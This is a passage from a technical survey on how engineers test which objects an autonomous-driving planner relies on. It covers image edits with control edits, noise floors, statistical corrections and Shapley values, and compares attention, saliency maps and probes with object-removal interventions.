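Generated scenes need a control as well. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) compares how a planner performs on edited and unedited scenes from the same generator. The planner did substantially worse after every kind of edit. Both versions share the general look of generated video, so that look can't explain the drop. The edits may still have introduced their own artifacts, and testing an edit that changes nothing relevant would help reveal them.

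### Reinserting the object or changing the tool

The engineer can also erase the van, put it back and compare the plan with the one for the untouched image. If she pastes back the van's original pixels, any change in the plan must come from the border of the patch or from changes elsewhere in the image. This is a good way to detect an editing tool that alters the whole picture. It doesn't test the background that the tool filled in behind the van, because the van covers it again. If a generator draws a new van instead, the planner may respond to small differences between the two vans.

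Another check is to repeat the removal with a second editing tool. If the path moves 2 m forward with both, an artifact from just one tool is unlikely to be the cause. If it moves forward with one and to the left with the other, the engineer shouldn't attribute either shift to the van. Panda and colleagues could run this check. They used the Google tool for their results and maintain a second removal pipeline built from the open models LaMa and FLUX Fill, but they don't compare the two. Even if the results agreed, both tools could share a flaw, such as leaving the van's shadow in place.

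### Comparing edited and real images inside the network

The network's features can help show whether an edited image is unusual. The engineer runs the planner on real frames of empty road and saves its features for the area where the van was. She then measures how far each real frame's features are from those of its nearest neighbours among the other real frames, and does the same for the edited frame. If the edited frame is much further from its neighbours than the real frames are from theirs, it is probably unusual for the network.

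The edited frame has to be compared with real images of empty road. Comparing it only with its original, as Panda and colleagues do, mixes the effect of the artifacts with the effect of removing the van, which should change the features even without artifacts. The FID score doesn't solve this either, because it uses features from another network, and the planner may be sensitive to different things.

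A small distance suggests that an edit is harmless but doesn't prove it, because two images can be close on average across thousands of features and still differ in the few that control braking. This check is better at finding bad edits than at confirming harmless ones.

### Frames in which the object was never there

The best comparison is with a scene in which the object was really absent. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) made this comparison in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* for networks that label each pixel as road, sidewalk, car and so on. When they erased cars from photographs, the accuracy of road labels changed noticeably in 21% of images and that of sidewalk labels in 22%. They concluded that the network uses cars to tell roads from sidewalks.

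They then measured the overlap between the predicted and correct areas in unedited photographs. The last row is for a network they had also trained on images with erased objects.

| | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with removal | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The original network was much less accurate on real streets without cars, as the edits had suggested. This comparison alone isn't decisive, because streets without cars may differ in other ways, such as having rougher surfaces or less distinct kerbs. The second network provides better evidence, because training on edited images improved its results on real photographs without cars but not on those with cars. That pattern would be hard to explain if the edits had revealed only a sensitivity to artifacts.

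Shetty and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that artifacts can't explain their findings because removing an object affected only certain classes, and artifacts should affect all of them. But an edited patch of asphalt could easily disturb the labels for road and sidewalk while leaving those for sky and trees unchanged. The pattern rules out an artifact that has the same effect everywhere, but not one whose effect depends on where the edit is.

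For a planner, the engineer could look for recordings of the same street on days with and without a parked van. She could also use a simulator to separate exactly the effect of removing the van from the effect of the editing artifacts. She renders the scene with and without the van, then uses her editing tool to erase the van from the first render. The difference between the plans for the erased and the truly empty scenes is the effect of the artifacts. The result may not carry over fully to camera images, since the tool may handle simulated streets better or worse than real ones.

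### Subtracting the effect of the control

Suppose erasing a van shifts the end of the planned path by 0.60 m, and a matched control edit on an empty patch shifts it by 0.25 m. The van's absence seems to account for the remaining 0.35 m.

As with the paraphrase control for text, this subtraction works only if both shifts are in the same direction. If the original path ends 10 m ahead, the same measurements fit both of these cases.

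| | Control shifts the path forward | Control shifts the path back |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
| Control edit | 10.25 m | 9.75 m |
| Van erased | 10.60 m | 10.60 m |
| Van erased, compared with control edit | 0.35 m | 0.85 m |

In the second case, the artifacts hide part of the van's effect. If the path can also move sideways, that effect could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85 m. The engineer can avoid this ambiguity by comparing the plan for the erased version directly with the plan for the control edit, as in the last row.

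A second assumption is that artifacts have the same effect in both edits. They may have more effect where the van was, because the tool had to generate more of the image there. They may also matter more once the van is gone. A car that has to stop behind a van will stop whether or not a nearby patch of road looks odd, but on an open road the same patch might make it slow down. If the artifacts at the van's position account for the full 0.60 m, the van's absence had no effect.

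The 0.60 m shift is therefore too uncertain to report as the van's effect, and 0.35 m is an estimate that depends on both assumptions. With a single control edit, the engineer can't tell whether 0.25 m is typical, so more controls would make the comparison stronger. If she edits 19 similar empty patches and none shifts the path by as much as 0.60 m, the van's removal ranks first among 20 edits. That would happen only 5% of the time if the removal were no different from the controls.

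### Whether sensitivity to artifacts is a finding in itself

One could object that a planner should not change its path because of an odd patch of asphalt, whatever caused the patch. Real roads have repairs, puddles and oil stains, and real cameras have dirty lenses. If an edit that leaves the traffic unchanged moves the path by 0.25 m, it has exposed a weakness the engineer should know about, and subtracting those 0.25 m would hide it.

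Her finding concerns the planner's robustness and doesn't show that the planner relies on the van. Problems with robustness and reliance also need different remedies. More varied training images might make a planner less sensitive to odd textures, but a planner that ignores pedestrians needs to learn to respond to them. Reporting the control's effect separately preserves both findings.

The weakness matters more if the planner could encounter similar images on the road. Hooker and colleagues' classifier failed almost completely when they replaced 90% of the pixels, but no camera on a working car produces such images. Chang and colleagues consider any explanation that depends on unfamiliar inputs unsatisfactory, because a classifier's behaviour on them is poorly defined. That seems too strict for a safety test, since cars do encounter unfamiliar scenes. If a generated patch changes the planned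 path, the engineer can look for real counterparts, such as fresh asphalt or a smear on the lens, and check whether they change it too.

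## How the effect of a scene change is measured

Even with a clean edit, whether an object seems to matter depends on which outcome an engineer compares and on how much the plan varies without any edit. For example, if she erases a pedestrian, the car might plan to stop 1 m before the crosswalk instead of 5 m before it. The network's decision is still "Stop", but the end of its path has moved by 4 m.

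### Five outcomes to compare

| Outcome | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Stop" becomes "Go" without the pedestrian | The car still stops, but 4 m further on |
| Planned speed | A slow car ahead makes the network slow down | The network overtakes the slow car at an unchanged speed |
| Distance between two paths | The network overtakes the slow car | A 1 m shift towards a cyclist gives the same value as a 1 m shift away from her |
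| Distance between two sets of sampled paths | All paths went straight, and now half go left and half go right | The network generates a dangerous path once in 100 runs, and the engineer samples ten |
| Collisions in closed loop | A slight drift builds up until the car hits a parked van | The network ignores a pedestrian who happens to have crossed before the car arrives |

The slow car is an example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, who combine speed and path so that they catch both reactions. They divide each change by its noise floor and keep the larger result:

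R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. If removing the slow car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m, R is 1.5. If removing another object changes the speed by 1.8 m/s and the path by 1.4 m, R is 0.93, so that object doesn't count as relevant, although two changes this close to their limits may rarely occur together by chance.

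The measured outcome should also be something used to control the car. A scene edit that moves only the last four of PlanT 2.0's waypoints would increase waypoint displacement without changing the target speed, which is computed from the third and fourth waypoints.

### What an average path can hide

Panda and colleagues compare the average of the paths sampled for the original scene with the average for the edited scene. They argue against using the closest pair of paths, one from each set, because a path from the edited scene could land near an original path by chance and make the object's effect look small.

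An average can also hide an effect. Suppose ten sampled paths all stay behind a slow van on a road with a free lane on each side. The engineer makes the van stationary, and now five paths pass 3 m to its left and five pass 3 m to its right. The average path still goes straight and would take the car into the van.

Wang and colleagues' measure for generated video matches each path with the nearest one in the other set. It would detect this split, but it can miss a change in how often the network chooses each manoeuvre. Suppose that before an edit, nine paths stop after 8 m and one continues for 20 m, and that after the edit, one stops and nine continue. Every path still has a close match in the other set.

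The energy distance catches both changes:

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are random draws from the original paths, Y and Y′ from the edited ones, and E is the average. The table uses sideways position for the van and distance to the end point for the stops.

| | Paths split around the van | Nine stops become one |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0 m | 9.6 m |
| Average distance to the nearest path | 3 m | 0 m |
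| Energy distance | 3 m | 15.4 m |

### Setting a noise floor

For a network that generates its paths from random noise, the engineer can run the unedited scene many times with different seeds and measure the distances between the runs. She might use the 95th percentile of these distances as the noise floor. If her test compares averages of six paths, she should calculate the noise floor from averages of six too. For example, if the end points of single paths have a standard deviation of 2 m, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/6), or about 1.2 m, so a shift of 1 m could easily be due to noise. The unstable rankings in the Alpamayo 1 study show why measuring the noise floor matters.

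If a network always gives the same plan for the same input, running it with different random seeds doesn't help. The tester then needs a change that should make no difference, such as reordering the list of objects, which is how Lusvarghi and Gozalvez obtained their limits. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar check on their text edits. They fed each model its own unedited text through the procedure they used for the edited versions, so any change in the path would have come from the procedure itself.

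A single floor for all scenes is convenient but crude, because a network's output may switch between waiting and going at a junction but hardly vary on an open road. If the network reliably slows by 1.5 m/s for a pedestrian on the open road, a floor of 2.0 m/s hides this effect.

### Testing one object, then thirty

To detect such an effect, the engineer can repeat the comparison within the scene by running the original and edited versions with the same eight seeds. For each seed, she subtracts one planned distance from the other. She needs an outcome whose change can be positive or negative, such as distance travelled or sideways position, rather than the distance between the two paths, which is never negative.

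Suppose the car plans to travel further without the pedestrian in all eight pairs. If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences can have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, and all eight signs match in only two of these, so the p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%. If the signs are mixed, the p-value is the share of combinations that would give an average difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. For a planner without randomness, eight different orders of the object list can replace the seeds.

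With three seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 25%. Manalu et al. and Panda et al. both used three seeds, which is too few to establish one object's effect in one scene with this test. Their averages can still be reliable because they cover many scenes. Running a hundred seeds on a single frame would not show whether the effect holds on other streets.

Testing 30 objects at a 5% threshold will produce 1.5 false positives on average if none of the objects has an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's floor is stricter, because reordering exceeded each limit in only 1% of cases. But if removing irrelevant objects causes as much variation as reordering does, the limit for speed alone would wrongly flag at least one object in 26% of scenes with 30 such objects.

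The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 30, or 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The engineer then needs at least 11 seeds per object, because ten differences give a p-value of 0.20% even when they all have the same sign. Including the original scene, the test takes 31 × 11 = 341 runs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 30, and accepts every object up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted objects at or below 5%. In this invented example with 12 seeds, the other 25 p-values are all above 5%.

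| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.17% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 0.17% | 0.83% |

Two objects pass the Bonferroni correction and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for objects that deserve a closer look, while Bonferroni suits a claim about a particular object. In either case, she should estimate each effect's size from new seeds, because the objects that pass tend to be those whose effects were overestimated.

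### Two causes that each stop the car

Removing an object may have no effect because something else in the scene produces the same plan, and using more seeds doesn't help in that case. Suppose a car approaches a red light and a pedestrian, and its planned speed is 0. Removing only the light or only the pedestrian leaves the speed at 0, but removing both raises it to 8 m/s.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides this joint effect between the two causes. It adds the objects to an empty scene in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes when it joins. If the light comes first, it lowers the speed by 8 m/s and the pedestrian then changes nothing. If the pedestrian comes first, she gets the 8 m/s and the light gets nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 4 m/s. For n objects, the value of object i is

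φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of objects that leaves out i, |S| is the number of objects in S, and v(S) is the reduction in speed when only the objects in S are present.

The values always add up to the total effect, here 8 m/s, and neither cause gets zero. But no single edit produces 4 m/s, and very different networks can produce the same values.

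| How the network responds | Speed with neither | Light only | Pedestrian only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough to stop it | 8 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 m/s | −8 m/s |
| Each slows it by half | 8 m/s | 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s | 0 |
| It stops only for both together | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s | +8 m/s |

The network in the last row would drive at full speed toward a pedestrian if the light were green, yet the pedestrian has the same Shapley value as in the first row. The rows differ in their interaction, which is the reduction in speed caused by both objects together minus the reductions that each causes alone.

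The values also depend on what counts as one object. Panda and colleagues give an example with a person on the crosswalk and two red lights. If any one of the three is enough to stop the car, each gets a value of 8/3, or about 2.7 m/s. If the engineer counts the two lights as one object, the person's value rises to 4 m/s, although the network's behavior has not changed.

Exact values require a run for every combination of objects, or 32,768 runs for 15 objects and more than a billion for 30. Many of these scenes would also be nearly empty, and in camera images they would be mostly filled-in patches. If the engineer already suspects that two objects call for the same action, the four runs in the table take less computation and are more informative.

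### PixelSHAP

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. PixelSHAP detects and outlines the objects in an image, hides different combinations of them and asks the model the same question each time. Here v(S) is the similarity between the new answer and the original, calculated from numerical representations of the two texts.

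Goldshmidt compared three ways of hiding an object. A mask that follows the object's outline leaves a recognisable silhouette. A full rectangle hides the shape but may also cover neighbouring objects. The third method covers the rectangle but leaves any other objects inside it visible. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on everyday photographs, along with two simple rules for choosing an object.

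| Method | Share of images in which the top object was the right one | Drop in similarity when the top object was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 57.6% | 24.8 |
| Full rectangle | 53.2% | 30.3 |
| Rectangle that spares neighbours | 60.6% | 27.6 |
| Choose the largest object | 22.7% | 23.7 |
| Choose the most central object | 37.5% | 20.9 |

Of the three masks, the full rectangle changed the answers most, but testing with it identified the right object least often, probably because it also hid parts of other objects. A larger change in the answers therefore does not mean the test is better. The "right" object was the one GPT-4o itself had named as necessary for answering the question, so the labels show which object a model should use, which may not be the one it did use.

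In *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), Goldshmidt applied the method to driving. Three annotators prepared 250 dashcam images by choosing an object at random and writing a question that required looking at it. To save time, the method samples combinations, typically using 100 to 300 queries for a scene with 10 to 15 objects.

The first paper hides each object separately, then hides some random combinations of objects. It cites a 92% correlation between single-object results and exact Shapley values, from earlier work on text prompts. That average doesn't guarantee accuracy in the crosswalk example, where hiding either cause alone doesn't change the decision. Testing few combinations could miss exactly the cases where Shapley values are useful.

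PixelSHAP also measures text. Hiding the pedestrian may remove her from the answer even though the car would still wait for the light. Panda and colleagues point out that a text answer may also stay the same when the path changes. To test a planner, an engineer would have to measure planned speed or a distance between paths instead of the similarity between answers.

### Accuracy against a recorded path

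Driving benchmarks often score a plan by its distance from the path the human driver took. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much this score depends on the cameras. They altered the VAD planner's inputs on nuScenes and also measured how often its planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Input | Average error over 3 s | Paths that cross the road edge |
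|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| The car's speed halved | 3.19 m | 2.83% |
| The car's speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 7.01% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its error rose by only 9 cm. A small network without cameras, which used the car's speed, acceleration, rotation and a driving command, had an error of 35 cm. Li and colleagues explain that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing the current motion is usually enough.

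A change in error doesn't show how far the plan moved. If the original plan has an error of e₀ and the new plan has an error of e₁, the distance between the plans can be anything from |e₁ − e₀| to e₀ + e₁. Blanking the images therefore moved the plan by between 0.09 and 0.83 m, so VAD may rely on its cameras considerably more than the 9 cm change in error suggests. But halving the speed moved the plan by at least 2.82 m, so the car's own motion still dominates even if blanking the images moved the plan by the full 0.83 m.

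Guo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because SparseDrive's error changed little in their audit. But blanking out the flagged road users also moved the path very little, so comparing the two plans directly might not have shown much either. In a synthetic scene where a planner braked for irrelevant objects, the same kind of edit lengthened its path from 23.0 to 35.9 m.

Using several measures helps to expose what a single score misses. When Li and colleagues switched on UniAD's post-processing, its collision rate fell from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of paths that crossed the road edge rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. They called for more varied data and measures.

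Later benchmarks moved away from comparing a planner's output with one recorded path. Bench2Drive lets the planner drive in a simulator, and NAVSIM simulates the planned path among road users that don't react to it. Guo and colleagues describe both as responses to the gap between open-loop error and closed-loop driving. These benchmarks better measure how well a planner drives, but testing whether it needs its cameras still requires running it with and without them.

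### From one plan to a whole drive

In closed loop, the car follows only the beginning of each planned path before the network makes a new plan. If an edit to the scene shifts only the last second of the path, the car may never drive the shifted part. A small shift at the start can persist, because the next plan begins from the car's new position.

Suppose an edit adds a sideways shift of b during each half-second, and the network's next plan leaves a proportion a of the existing offset uncorrected. The offset e then develops as

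e_next = a × e + b

With b at 0.1 m, ten plans over five seconds give these results.

| Response to the existing offset | Offset after 5 s |
|---|---|
| Corrects half of it (a = 0.5) | 0.20 m |
| Leaves it as it is (a = 1) | 1.00 m |
| Increases it by a tenth (a = 1.1) | 1.59 m |

An open-loop test of the first frame gives the same 0.1 m in all three cases. The engineer could estimate *a* by starting the car half a metre to one side and checking how far the plan brings it back. A network trained only on good driving may correct poorly, because its training data contains few examples of cars out of position.

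Li and colleagues see value in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Open-loop tests can use real recordings, while simulators still differ from real roads in how they look and how other drivers behave.

Studies of single-object edits have mostly measured either open-loop or closed-loop effects, and Guo and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work. Song and colleagues' training experiment allows a rough comparison. Leaving out the car's motion and route lowered the open-loop score by 38 points but the closed-loop score by only 13. The gap shows that one score can't replace the other, but because they measure different things, it doesn't show how much the car corrected its errors during closed-loop driving.

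### Whether the response is correct

A large response can still be wrong, so the engineer has to decide beforehand how the plan should change.

Guo and colleagues include such a test in CADET. They alter an object that should matter, for example by making the car ahead brake, and define an expected direction of change, Δ*. The response counts as correct if

(new plan − original plan) · Δ* > 0

where the dot multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results. Suppose the planned distances change from 5, 10 and 15 m to 5, 9 and 12 m, and the car should slow down, so Δ* is (−1, −1, −1). The changes are 0, −1 and −3, which gives +4, a correct response. If the car sped up instead, the result would be negative.

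In a synthetic benchmark, the untreated planner responded correctly in 69% of cases. After the researchers blanked out every high-influence object, this fell to 17%, but CADET's stability score rose from 0.82 to 0.97. The planner had become more stable partly because it no longer responded to real hazards.

The test doesn't distinguish between a planner that doesn't respond and one that responds in the wrong direction. It also accepts a response of any size in the right direction. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian 20 m away has to brake at 10² / (2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s², to stop in time. If it brakes at only 1 m/s², it passes the test but reaches the pedestrian at 7.7 m/s. For such scenes, the engineer should specify a minimum response as well as a direction.

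The expected change also depends on the rest of the scene. If the light is green, erasing the pedestrian should let the car continue. If the light is red, the car should still wait, and a planner that raises the car's speed from 0 to 8 m/s would make it run the light.

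## Whether attention, saliency maps and probes agree with interventions

Removing 30 objects one at a time can take 341 runs of a planner if an engineer repeats every test with 11 seeds. Reading the attention weights takes one run, as do many saliency maps, and a trained probe adds almost no computation. If their results matched those from removing objects, she could skip most of the editing.

### Attention and removal in the same planner

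Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention weights with object removal in PlanT 2.0, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes from two CARLA towns. They removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. They then checked whether the attention weights from the unedited scene identified the same objects.

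PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, so there are 64 weights for how strongly one output attends to one object. The researchers tried three ways of combining them.

| Method | How it combines the weights |
|---|---|
| Last | Averages the eight heads of the final layer and ignores the other layers |
| Sum | Adds the weights from all heads and layers |
| Rollout | Averages the heads in each layer, then multiplies the layers together to follow information that reaches the output through other objects |

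For each object, they added up the scores for the outputs that control the car, which are two of the waypoints and all the path points. They ranked the objects by this total and looked for the first sharp drop, where one object's score was more than β times the next one's. They counted every object above the drop as relevant according to attention.

Last had the lowest recall (the share of relevant objects that attention flagged) and the lowest precision (the share of flagged objects that were relevant). Rollout had higher precision than Sum but lower recall. The table shows Sum's results at the β values that gave the highest recall (1.1) and the highest precision (2.0).

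| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged | Precision, two objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

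Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention indicates correlation rather than causation. They suggest that PlanT 2.0 attends to the vehicle directly ahead because the expert it imitates adjusts its speed to that vehicle. On a simple road, that is usually the right vehicle to attend to. At one intersection, however, the model attended to a car ahead that was already leaving and not to a car crossing the planned path.

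### How much of the disagreement comes from the test

The low recall with two relevant objects may come partly from the rule for finding the drop. Suppose three objects have attention scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and the first two are relevant. The first score is 1.2 times the second, so with β at 1.1 the rule counts this as the drop and flags only the first object. With β at 2.0 it would flag both. A rule that always flagged one of the two relevant objects would have a recall of 50%, close to the 48% in the table. A better test would check whether the two relevant objects have the two highest scores.

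The precision figures also seem to include scenes with no relevant object, since the paper excludes these only when calculating recall. Any object that attention flags in these scenes is a false positive. The rule compares objects only with one another, so the car ahead can score twice as high as the next object even if neither affects the plan. This could explain why precision is so low on straight roads, where recall is highest. It is also hard to say whether 28% is poor without knowing how often a randomly chosen object is relevant. If one object in 20 were relevant, random choice would be right only 5% of the time.

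The limits of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m lower the precision further. If removing a car changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s, the car counts as irrelevant, and flagging it counts as a false positive for attention. The limits are this high because reordering the object list changes the plan. Averaging the plans over 16 random orders would reduce this noise to roughly a quarter, if the variations are independent, and would make it possible to lower the 2.0 m/s limit to about 0.5 m/s.

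Removing one object at a time also lowers measured precision when either of two objects is enough to cause the same action, as in a queue. Attention may flag the car ahead and be marked wrong because removing that car alone doesn't change the action. But such overlapping causes should be most common at intersections, where precision is higher, so they probably aren't the main reason for the low figures. The paper doesn't report precision with lower limits or with pairs of objects removed, so we can't tell how much either change would raise it.

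Even with high limits, which leave only objects with a large effect on the plan, attention missed about 15% of the relevant objects at intersections that had just one. Some of these misses may be noise, since removing an object also changes the order of the list. Noise is a less likely explanation for the missed crossing car, which an engineer who relied on attention would have overlooked.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how clearly each method separates relevant from irrelevant objects. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times as large for removal as for attention. However, an object counts as irrelevant when removing it has a small effect, so the ratio for removal is large partly by definition.

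### What the original PlanT test measured

Renz and colleagues had reported much better results for attention in the first PlanT. They ran the planner once, found the vehicle with the highest total attention and let the rule-based expert drive while it could see only that vehicle. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could see only the nearest vehicle.

This shows that attention usually picks out the vehicle the expert needs to see. The score doesn't depend on PlanT's own path, so the test can't show whether PlanT relies on that vehicle. PlanT often does, because it learned by imitating this expert, but it could rely on a different one.

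The test also doesn't penalise false positives. Suppose a car drives through 100 scenes and has to respond to another vehicle in only 20 of them. Attention selects one vehicle in every scene, and in those 20 it selects the right one. An expert that sees only the selected vehicle drives perfectly, although the precision is 20%.

Renz and colleagues also compared attention with removal. They removed vehicles one at a time from the input of another planner, PlanCNN, and ranked them by how far its waypoints moved. When the expert was given only the top-ranked vehicle, it kept 82.8% of its score, 14 points less than with PlanT's attention ranking. This gap doesn't show that attention is better than removal, because the two methods were applied to different networks. PlanCNN may rely on less useful vehicles, in which case removal would have identified them correctly. Applying both methods to PlanT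 would have shown whether the method or the network caused the gap.

In one failure, PlanT gave the most attention to a vehicle close behind it and missed the relevant vehicle. Deleting the rear vehicle would show whether it affected the path or only received attention.

### Masking what a steering network attends to

Researchers began checking attention against edits well before PlanT. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict how sharply a car should turn. The network divides the image into a grid of 200 cells, computes a feature vector for each and multiplies that vector by an attention weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.

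Low attention is more informative than high attention in this network, because a cell with a weight near zero can contribute almost nothing to the output. Kim and Canny explain that the network has to attend to any area that might matter before its later layers can determine whether it does. For example, it attends to trees and bushes where road signs often stand, much as a person glances at something to find out what it is.

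In a transformer such as PlanT 2.0, even low attention to an object is hard to interpret. Information about a van may enter another vehicle's vector in an early layer and affect the plan from there, even if the van receives little direct attention from the output.

Kim and Canny grouped the parts of the image the network attended to into "blobs", then blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect, so they removed those blobs from the map shown to the user.

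These percentages could be too high or too low. Black patches can themselves disturb a network, which would make some irrelevant blobs seem to matter. But if the left and right lane markings each provide enough information to steer, masking only one may change nothing. The network also predicts only steering, so a car ahead that should affect speed may count as spurious. The experiment still gave early evidence that a driving network can attend strongly to things it doesn't use.

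### Checking saliency maps

A saliency map can look convincing even if it gives little information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in image classifiers in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. The second compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

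Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Randomizing the network's weights hardly changed the guided backpropagation maps, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out a bird in the map after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values had almost no similarity to the original. An engineer who judged the map by its appearance would miss this change.

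*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers placed several objects in each image and trained networks to use only one of them, so the method may be less flawed than the 2018 results suggested. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the original tests to object detectors.

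Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network. The map could still highlight the wrong car. To check whether the network relies on the highlighted pixels, an engineer has to change them, as the PilotNet researchers did when they shifted the marked parts of the image.

A common version of this check deletes pixels in order of saliency and records how quickly the network's output falls. A faster fall means a more accurate map. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) applied it to a pedestrian detector on two sets of driving video, PIE and JAAD. The results depended on how confident the detector was before the deletion. Among detections of similar confidence, maps from D-RISE, one of the methods tested, were still less accurate on PIE than on JAAD over the middle of the confidence range. A saliency method that works on one set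 of streets may therefore work less well on another, even with the same network.

One can also build a saliency map directly from interventions. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) does this for end-to-end planners by searching for image regions whose removal changes the planned path substantially, but which leave it nearly unchanged when everything else is removed.

Combining the two conditions helps when several objects would each cause the same action. If a red light and a pedestrian would each be enough to stop the car, removing only the light has no effect, but keeping only the light still makes the car stop. However, the method fills the hidden regions with a fixed value, so the path may partly reflect how the planner handles unfamiliar images.

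### Information that a probe can read

A planner may not use everything that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose its internal vector has two numbers. The first is 1 if a vehicle is close ahead, the second is 1 if the traffic light is red, and the planned speed is

8 − 8 × (first number)

A probe could read the light's colour from the second number with perfect accuracy. But changing that number would not affect the speed, so the planner would run the red light.

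*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a real network, one that solves Sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. Using simple probes, the researchers could read many properties of the puzzles from the network's activations. When they removed the directions the probes had used, the network's performance changed little, or no more than when they removed random directions.

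Such a result doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. The network may hold a second copy that the probe didn't use, just as a planner's BEV grid can still represent a van after an engineer has blanked out the van's agent query.

In other cases, interventions support the probe's result. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board. A probe can also fail because it is trained to read the wrong property. For Othello-GPT, simple probes worked well once researchers described each piece as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

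### Features that respond to a red light

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* looks for readable information without choosing in advance what to look for. The researchers built a planner that takes the front camera image, the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight) as input. Its internal vector starts from the motion and the route and is then updated with information from the image. The planner then generates 50 paths and selects one.

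A sparse autoencoder converts this vector into 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time. Features that tend to be active together formed four groups, and the most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. This shows that the autoencoder can find meaningful structure. But the planner receives the route instruction as an input, so the match provides little evidence about what the planner gets from its camera.

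To measure the camera's contribution, the researchers ran each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two versions of the car's past motion, standing still and driving at about 6 m/s. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
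| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image therefore plays a part in about a third of the variation. These shares depend on the chosen inputs. Telling the planner to turn left on a straight road is a drastic change, and a smaller range of instructions would have made the image's share larger. The shares also measure variation in the features rather than in the path, so a red light could change only a few features and still stop the car.

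The researchers next had an image editor change traffic lights or add and remove pedestrians and signs, while keeping the route and past motion the same. They produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. In one, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a clearly visible stop sign shortened the path only slightly. The paper shows examples but doesn't give the average change in the path.

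The next experiment measured how much each feature changed when an edit gave the car a reason to stop, such as a red light. It compared this with how much the planned braking changed when the researchers increased only that feature and left the image unchanged, a method called steering.

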